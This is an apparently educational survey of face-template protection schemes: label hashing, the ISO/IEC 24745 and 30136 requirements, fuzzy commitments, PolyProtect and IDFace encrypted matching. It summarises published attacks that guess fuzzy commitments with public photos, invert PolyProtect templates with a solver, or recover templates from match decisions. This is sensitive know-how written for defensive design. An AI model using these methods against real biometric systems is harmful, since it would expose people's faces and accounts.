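Song and colleagues get a repeatable input by hashing the labels that several classifiers predict. They train the classifiers on the enrolled users, shuffling the users' labels differently for each one. At login, the system joins the predicted labels, combines them with a random value and hashes the result. On one face dataset, this accepted 98.6% of genuine attempts at a false acceptance rate of about 1 in 1.8 million.

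The design suits a fixed group of users, since the classifiers have to learn each new person. The classifiers also have an output for every enrolled user, so the operator has to guard their weights like those of a per-user classifier, even if the hashes reveal nothing.

### Three requirements and a scale of attackers

ISO/IEC 24745 is the international standard on the subject. Its current edition, *Information security, cybersecurity and privacy protection — Biometric information protection* (ISO/IEC, 2022), sets three main requirements for a protected template:

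- **Irreversibility.** A thief cannot work back from the protected template to the original biometric data.
- **Unlinkability.** A thief with two databases cannot tell which records belong to the same person.
- **Renewability.** After a leak, the operator can cancel a protected template and issue a different one from the same face.

Unlinkability and renewability both depend on making several different templates from one face. Gomez-Barrero (2025), in *ISO/IEC 30136 Performance Testing of Template Protection Schemes*, describes unlinkability as diversity in space, across services that use the templates at the same time, and renewability as diversity in time, before and after a leak.

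A scheme can meet these requirements against one attacker and fail against a better-informed one. The companion standard on testing, *Information technology — Performance testing of biometric template protection schemes* (ISO/IEC, 2018), therefore defines several attacker models. ISO/IEC is drafting its successor. Gomez-Barrero summarises the models as follows.

| Model | What the attacker has |
|---|---|
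| Naive | Protected templates and a system to query, but no knowledge of how it works and no large biometric database |
| Collision | A large biometric database and a system that produces similar protected templates |
| General, standard | The algorithm, the protected templates and statistics about the enrolled people, but not the secret key |
| General, advanced | The same, plus the ability to have chosen data encrypted and decrypted |
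| General, full disclosure | Everything, including the secret key |

The three general models apply Kerckhoffs's principle. The attacker knows the algorithm, so the secret is a key, which the operator can replace after a leak. Full disclosure tests what protection remains when the key has also leaked.

ISO/IEC 24745 excludes general key management, and ISO/IEC 30136 does not cover tests of traditional encryption. According to Gomez-Barrero, there is also no general method for calculating irreversibility, because neighbouring parts of a biometric template are correlated and the usual cryptographic assumption of uniform data does not hold.

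The main families of protection differ in where they put the secret.

| | Fuzzy commitment | Keyed transformation (PolyProtect) | Encrypted matching (IDFace) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stored | A mask and a hash | A transformed embedding | Encrypted templates and a public key |
| Secret | Only the biometric itself | Ten small numbers, for each person or the whole system | A decryption key on a separate server |
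| If the stored data leak | A thief can test public faces against them offline | A thief still needs the key | A thief has only unreadable data |
| If the secret leaks too | Anyone with the person's photograph can open the record | Most templates are invertible with random keys, few with selected ones | A thief can decrypt every template |

A transformation key or a decryption key that leaks without the database reveals nothing about anybody's face.

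### Fuzzy commitments: hiding a template behind a random code

A fuzzy commitment combines hashing with an error-correcting code, the kind of code that lets a receiver repair a damaged message. At enrolment, the system turns the embedding into a string of bits b and picks a random codeword c, which is a valid string in the code. It stores the mask

z = b ⊕ c

and a hash of c, then discards b and c. The symbol ⊕ means comparing two strings bit by bit and writing 1 wherever they differ.

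In a toy code that repeats each bit three times, a codeword could be 111 000. If the user's bits are 101 100, the mask is 010 100. At the next login, one bit has flipped and the camera gives 101 110. Combining this with the mask gives 111 010. The system takes a majority vote in each group of three and recovers 111 000, whose hash matches the stored one. A stranger's bits, such as 010 011, give 000 111, which has a different hash.

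A fuzzy extractor uses the same principle to produce a cryptographic key. At enrolment it derives a random-looking string from the sample, along with a helper string that can be made public. Any later sample that is close enough reproduces the same random-looking string when combined with the helper string. These guarantees hold only if the biometric itself is hard to guess.

Keller, Osadchy and Dunkelman (2020), in *Fuzzy Commitments Offer Insufficient Protection to Biometric Templates Produced by Deep Learning*, tested whether faces meet that condition. They enrolled 300 people from the LFW photographs and gave the attacker the stored masks and hashes, the public extractor, and one picture each of 5,449 other people. The attacker ran every picture through the login calculation offline and looked for a matching hash. At a false match rate (FMR) of 0.1%, the attack opened 96% of the accounts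 with FaceNet, 96% with a second extractor and 75% with a third.

Chance explains most of this result. With 5,449 pictures and an FMR of 1 in 1,000, a user has about five matches on average, and if every user were equally easy to match, 99.6% would have at least one. The actual figures are lower because the matches concentrate on some users, as they do in the attacks on many enrolled people. Keller and colleagues also found a match for 85% to 87% of the accounts when they compared the original embeddings, so turning the embeddings into bits was not the main problem.

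The false match rate (FMR) therefore limits how hard a commitment can be to guess. At an FMR of one in a million, a face offers about as much protection as a random six-digit PIN, and a thief with the stored hash can test a million PINs with no limit on attempts. A stricter threshold than in the 2020 experiment would force the attacker to collect more pictures, but public collections of faces are large.

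A successful guess also exposes the user's template, because combining the recovered codeword with the mask gives the exact bits b. Keller and colleagues trained a network to estimate the original embedding from those bits and used an existing generator to turn it into a face. At an FMR of 0.1%, the reconstructed faces matched the enrolled photograph for 80% of the 300 users and another photograph of the same person for 40%. In a separate test with 1,000 people, 65% matched the enrolled photograph on Amazon's service. The threshold for that test came from 1,000 pairs of strangers, so a single pair determined it, and the 65% figure is only a rough guide.

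Commitments can fail at unlinkability even without a reconstruction. In the commonly used linear codes, combining two codewords with ⊕ always gives another codeword. If two databases turn embeddings into bits in the same way and one person has a mask in each, combining the two masks gives a string close to a codeword, because the person's two bit strings are nearly equal. Masks from different people normally do not produce such a string.

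The scheme is much safer if its parts are stored separately. According to Keller and colleagues, the mask is usually on a token that the user holds, while the server keeps only the hash. A thief who copies the server's database then has hashes of random codewords, which are impractical to guess if the code has enough codewords. This works because the token is now the secret. The loss of accuracy depends on the conversion to bits. For FaceNet at an FMR of 0.1%, the share of genuine pairs accepted fell from 97% to 86%.

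### PolyProtect: a transformation with a small key

PolyProtect turns an embedding into a shorter list by putting groups of five numbers through a polynomial. With the embedding v, coefficients c and exponents e, the first protected number is

p₁ = c₁v₁^e₁ + c₂v₂^e₂ + c₃v₃^e₃ + c₄v₄^e₄ + c₅v₅^e₅.

The exponents are the numbers 1 to 5 in a random order, and the coefficients are five different nonzero whole numbers between −50 and 50. These ten numbers are the key. Each group of five embedding values can start after the previous group or overlap it by up to four values. Without overlap, an embedding of 512 values shrinks to 103, and with an overlap of three it shrinks to 255. The system compares protected templates directly by cosine similarity, without reversing the transformation.

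Many embeddings give the same protected template. In a simplified version with two numbers, 3v₁² − 2v₂, the inputs (0.1, 0.2) and (0.3, 0.32) both give −0.37, as do infinitely many others. A thief who knows the key has 103 equations for 512 unknowns and so cannot calculate the exact embedding.

However, an attacker needs only a close approximation of the original embedding. Krivokuća Hahn, Maceiras and Marcel (2026), in *A Deeper Dive into the Irreversibility of PolyProtect*, tested this under full disclosure, where the attacker has the algorithm, the key and the protected template. The attacker used a standard numerical solver to search for an embedding that maps to that template under the key. An inversion succeeded if the result matched the original embedding in a system without protection. Earlier tests had required the solver to reproduce both the length and the direction of the protected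 template. Requiring only the direction, which is all that cosine similarity measures, made the attack considerably stronger.

With random keys, the solver inverted 68.5% to 100% of the templates at an FMR of 0.1%, probably because one term dominates each protected number. In a 512-number embedding of length 1, a typical entry is about 0.044, its square is 0.002 and its cube is less than 0.0001. Unless the coefficients differ greatly, the term with exponent 1 outweighs the others, so each protected number is roughly one entry of the embedding times a known coefficient. This exposes about 103 of the 512 entries without overlap, which gives a similarity to the original embedding of about √(103/512) ≈ 0.45. An overlap of three exposes about 255 entries and gives a similarity of 0.71. Both similarities are well above common thresholds for face networks.

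As a remedy, Krivokuća Hahn and colleagues propose testing each key before using it. At enrolment, the system picks a random key, protects the person's template with it and runs the solver. If the solver's output matches the original template at a loose threshold (an FMR of 20%), the system discards the key and tries another. The table shows the range over two face networks and three image collections, at an FMR of 0.1%.

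| | No overlap, random keys | No overlap, selected keys | Overlap of 3, random keys | Overlap of 3, selected keys |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Templates inverted | 68.5–96.3% | 0–3.4% | 97.9–100% | 0.4–4.4% |
| Genuine pairs rejected | 0.3–3.3% | 5.9–20.3% | 0.1–1.1% | 0.9–8.5% |

Without protection, the same networks rejected 0.1% to 2.0% of genuine pairs. The researchers recommend an overlap of three, which reduces accuracy less. At NIST's false-match limit of 1 in 10,000, that setting with selected keys rejected 1.5% to 3.2% of genuine pairs on two collections, within NIST's recommended 5%. On pictures taken inside a car with a near-infrared camera, it rejected 10.4% and 13.7%. The solver inverted fewer than 1% of the templates at this threshold.

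These error rates may be slightly too low, because each person's samples were processed with that person's own key. A stranger's sample therefore differed from the user's in both face and key. When a login system applies the claimed user's key to every face it receives, only the faces differ.

Selecting a key took 26 to 30 minutes per person with an overlap of three, or 12 to 13 minutes with a looser test that let slightly more templates be inverted. Logins stay fast because the transformation is a short calculation. Selecting keys hardly changed unlinkability. On a scale from 0 (no links) to 1 (fully linkable), the templates scored 0.17 to 0.21 with random keys and 0.19 to 0.26 with selected ones. These scores are not negligible, since Gomez-Barrero shows that another scheme scored 0.02 with well-chosen keys and 0.45 with badly chosen ones.

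The key provides limited secrecy. About a trillion keys exist, few by cryptographic standards, and only about one in 450 passes the selection test. The full-disclosure results are therefore the ones to rely on, but the researchers chose the keys to defeat the same solver they then used for the evaluation. Someone might find a stronger method, just as the 2026 study improved on the earlier solver. Neither 2026 study tried a trained inverse network like those that reconstruct faces from ordinary templates.

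### One key for a whole system

Giving each person a separate key conflicts with one use the researchers had in mind, distributing humanitarian aid. An agency wants to detect people who register twice, but unlinkability means that two templates of the same person do not match if they were made with different keys. In *Is it Possible to Generate Irreversible PolyProtected Templates from Face Embeddings* (Krivokuća Hahn, Maceiras and Marcel, 2026), a duplicate check missed about 90% of such pairs. When everyone shared one key, it missed about as few duplicates as a check on unprotected templates.

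A shared key has to work for people whose faces were not used to choose it. The follow-up study used an overlap of three and compared a random shared key with three ways of selecting one. Each figure is the share of templates that the solver inverted at an FMR of 0.1%.

| How the shared key was chosen | Templates inverted |
|---|---|
| At random | 91.3–100% |
| From keys selected for individual people | 0.5–3.4% |
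| By testing keys on random vectors | 0.1–1.1% |
| By assembling a key from parts of good keys | 2.1–10.1% |

Testing keys on random vectors worked best and needs no biometric data, so an operator can search for keys before anyone enrols, which removes the half-hour wait. A 48-hour search found 104 keys at the strictest setting. The good keys had a very small coefficient on the linear term and a large one on the squared term. This pattern supports the explanation for why random keys failed, and squaring also hides the sign of the original number.

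Accuracy with one key for everyone was slightly lower than with selected keys for each person, and lower than with random keys. A single leak also exposes the key to everyone's template. Krivokuća Hahn and colleagues show that such a leak need not make the templates invertible, but the operator would have to replace all of them at once. That would require a fresh sample from every person, because the operator no longer has the embeddings. Two agencies that share a key could also link their records.

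### Matching on encrypted data

Ordinary encryption protects a stored template well, but the system has to decrypt the template to compare it. Homomorphic encryption avoids this by allowing arithmetic on encrypted numbers. A computer without the decryption key can combine the encrypted forms of 2 and 3 into an encrypted 5 without learning any of the three values.

That is enough for matching, because the similarity of two embeddings is a sum of products, but multiplying encrypted numbers is slow. *IDFace* (Kim, Paik and colleagues, 2025) avoids multiplication by simplifying the templates. In each template of 512 numbers, the system replaces the 341 furthest from zero with 1 or −1, according to their sign, and the rest with 0. For example, if it kept three of four numbers, a stored template (0.7, −0.1, −0.6, 0.4) and a fresh sample (0.6, 0.2, −0.7, 0.3) would both become (1, 0, −1, 1). To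 score the sample, the server adds the template's first and fourth encrypted numbers and subtracts the third, which gives an encrypted 3, the highest possible score. Because the numbers are small, several templates can also share the space that the encryption reserves for one.

Two servers split the work. The local server holds the encrypted database and the public key, which can encrypt but not decrypt. It receives the fresh template, calculates the encrypted scores and sends them to a key server. The key server decrypts the scores with the secret key and reports the best match only if its score exceeds the threshold.

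The table gives results for a search among one million people. Using fewer nonzero numbers from the fresh sample makes the search faster and slightly less accurate. The accuracy figures come from IJB-C, a demanding public benchmark.

| | No protection | 341 nonzero numbers | 127 | 63 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Search time | 0.063 s | 0.753 s | 0.232 s | 0.126 s |
| Storage | 2 GB | 6.6 GB | 4.7 GB | 4.1 GB |
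| Genuine pairs accepted at an FMR of 0.1% | 98.39% | 98.27% | 98.14% | 97.78% |
| Enrolled people found, with 1% of strangers wrongly matched | 96.42% | 95.95% | 95.72% | 95.19% |

The fastest setting takes twice as long as an unprotected search and loses about one percentage point of accuracy. Earlier schemes were far slower when Kim and colleagues rebuilt them on the same eight-core desktop processor. HERS took 49 seconds, and the slowest scheme would have taken more than three days, an estimate based on a smaller database. Another took 0.545 seconds but needed 132 gigabytes of storage. The timings used random vectors instead of face data, which should not matter because the amount of arithmetic does not depend on the values in the vectors.

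*IDFace* supports its security claim with a proof instead of a trial with a solver. If the encryption method is sound, the encrypted templates are computationally indistinguishable from random data to an attacker who has the public key and the encrypted database but not the secret key. Two encryptions of the same template also look unrelated, which gives unlinkability. This attacker is slightly stronger than the one in the standard model of ISO/IEC 30136, since anyone with the public key can encrypt chosen data, but weaker than the one in the advanced model, who can also have chosen data decrypted.

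Encryption gives no protection under full disclosure, because a thief with the database and the secret key can decrypt every simplified template, and these preserve similarities well enough for accurate recognition. PolyProtect with selected keys still resisted the solver in that situation. An operator who chooses encryption therefore has to keep the keys on separate, well-guarded hardware, and Kim and colleagues suggest a tamper-proof device for the key server. The operator can change the key without collecting new samples from users, because the key server can decrypt the old templates and encrypt them again.

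Replacing a key does not protect data that a thief has already copied. If the old secret key leaks later, that copy becomes readable.

### What a key does not prevent

A protected matcher must accept nearly every input that the unprotected one accepts, or it would reject legitimate users. It therefore also accepts a good photograph of the user, a generated face that matches the template, or a master face. These attacks work through the extractor, before the protection applies.

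ISO/IEC 30136 distinguishes a privacy compromise, in which the attacker discovers part of the person's biometric data, from a secrecy compromise, in which the attacker gets in as that person, possibly without learning anything about their face. In the attack on PolyProtect, the solver looks for an embedding that the key turns into the stored template. Even if that embedding is nothing like the original, and so counts as a failed inversion, it may still pass at the protected system and allow a secrecy compromise. The attacker would need the key and a way to submit embeddings directly. Renewability helps because, after the operator changes the key, an embedding computed for the old one is unlikely to match.

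The fresh sample is also briefly unprotected. In *IDFace* the local server receives the new template in readable form, so an intruder who stays on that server can collect the templates of everyone who logs in, even though the stored database is useless to them. PolyProtect and fuzzy commitments also start from an unprotected embedding. Some encrypted schemes other than *IDFace* can encrypt the fresh sample too. Where the fresh template is exposed, isolated hardware can shield it, but the key cannot.

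A system that compares templates under encryption still has to reveal its decisions, and Rahimi and colleagues showed that thousands of them can give away a template. The *IDFace* proof does not cover this kind of leak because it assumes an attacker who has copied data but does not query the system. An intruder who controls the local server could send the key server as many comparisons as it will answer. The key server should therefore keep its own count of requests for each enrolled person, instead of relying on a limit at the login page, and should never return the scores it decrypts.
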